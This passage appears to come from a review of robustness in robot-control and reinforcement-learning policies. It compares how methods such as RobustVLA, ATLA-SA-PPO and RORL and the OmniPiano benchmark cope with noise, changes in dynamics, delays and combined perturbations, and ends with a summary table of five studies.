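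RobustVLA adds two penalties to the training objective. One discourages the policy from reacting sharply to small changes in its input. The other discourages large changes in its average action from one training update to the next. Zhang and colleagues derive both penalties from upper bounds on the lost return. The bound for action noise contains the term

$$\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $d$ is the number of action dimensions. The second penalty doesn't reduce this term. It limits a separate term for changes during training, so the bound doesn't explain why the finished policy should tolerate noisy actions better.

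In practice, RobustVLA did slightly better than OpenVLA-OFT, averaging 82.5% compared with 80.6% across five image changes, and 54.8% compared with 53.5% across three noise levels. Removing either penalty lowered success in a test that combined rotation with noise. RobustVLA also trained with noisy observations and actions, which may explain part of its advantage. Zhang and colleagues left changes in dynamics for future work, so their results cover only two of the three kinds.

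### Several changes at once

A physical robot can have a worn motor and a noisy sensor while moving on an unfamiliar floor. Chen and colleagues built two tests that combine several perturbations, using settings from earlier robotics work. The Hopper test varied friction, mass and motor strength, pushed the robot, added noise to its torques and delayed its actions. The Pusher test, in which a simulated arm pushes an object to a goal, varied the arm, the object, the sensors and the timing, and moved the goal by 25 centimetres.

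They tested the online and offline methods they considered strongest, ATLA-SA-PPO and RORL respectively. Under the combined changes, both methods scored less than half of their scores in the nominal environment, and the combination lowered scores more than any one of the changes alone.

Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. On Hopper, the second most harmful change was a delay of only one or two steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), which cut the score by about two-thirds because a late correction can make a balancing robot fall. On Pusher, it was moving the goal, which cut the score by about a quarter.

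The ranking of dynamics on Pusher depends heavily on the chosen ranges. The test multiplied the mass of the arm's parts by 0.03 to 32 and the resistance in its joints by up to 1,800, while the sensor noise was only an eighth of each reading's normal spread. It's therefore not surprising that the changes in dynamics did the most harm. The Hopper ranges were much narrower, with masses between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal, so the Hopper result is better evidence that realistic changes in dynamics matter.

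Combined changes can do less or more harm than their separate effects suggest. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RIPT-VLA succeeded in 79.0% of attempts with a rotated image and 84.7% with action noise, but adding the noise to the rotation lowered its success only to 78.2%. OpenVLA succeeded in 41.6% and 53.6% of attempts under the separate changes. If the changes had acted independently, it would have succeeded in at least 22% of attempts under both, but it succeeded in only 10.8%. A tester therefore has to run the combination rather than calculate its result from separate tests.

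*OmniPiano* added disturbances one at a time to the three-handed *Für Elise*, first to the observations, then to the rewards, actions, gravity and hand pose. PPO's performance declined as the disturbances accumulated. Because the order was always the same, the experiment can't separate the harm that the change in gravity did by itself from the harm it did to a policy already impaired by noisy actions. Testing every combination would separate them, but five disturbances have 31 possible combinations, even if each disturbance is tested at only one size.

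### The five comparisons

| Study | Components changed | Policies | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glossop and colleagues | Observations, actions and external forces | PPO, SAC, RARL and RAP, mainly on a cart-pole | The most harmful component depended on the shape of the disturbance |
| Gu and colleagues | Observations and actions on the same policies; environment on others | PPO and SAC on HalfCheetah | Noise did more harm to PPO when it was absent from training |
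| Chen and colleagues | Observations, actions, dynamics and delays | 14 robust and two standard methods on Hopper | Different methods led on different components |
| Zhang and colleagues | Camera images and actions | Robot-arm policies that follow instructions | Results varied widely within each kind of change |
| *OmniPiano* | Observations, actions, rewards, gravity, friction and starting pose | PPO playing the piano with two or three hands | Altered actions and starting poses did the most harm |
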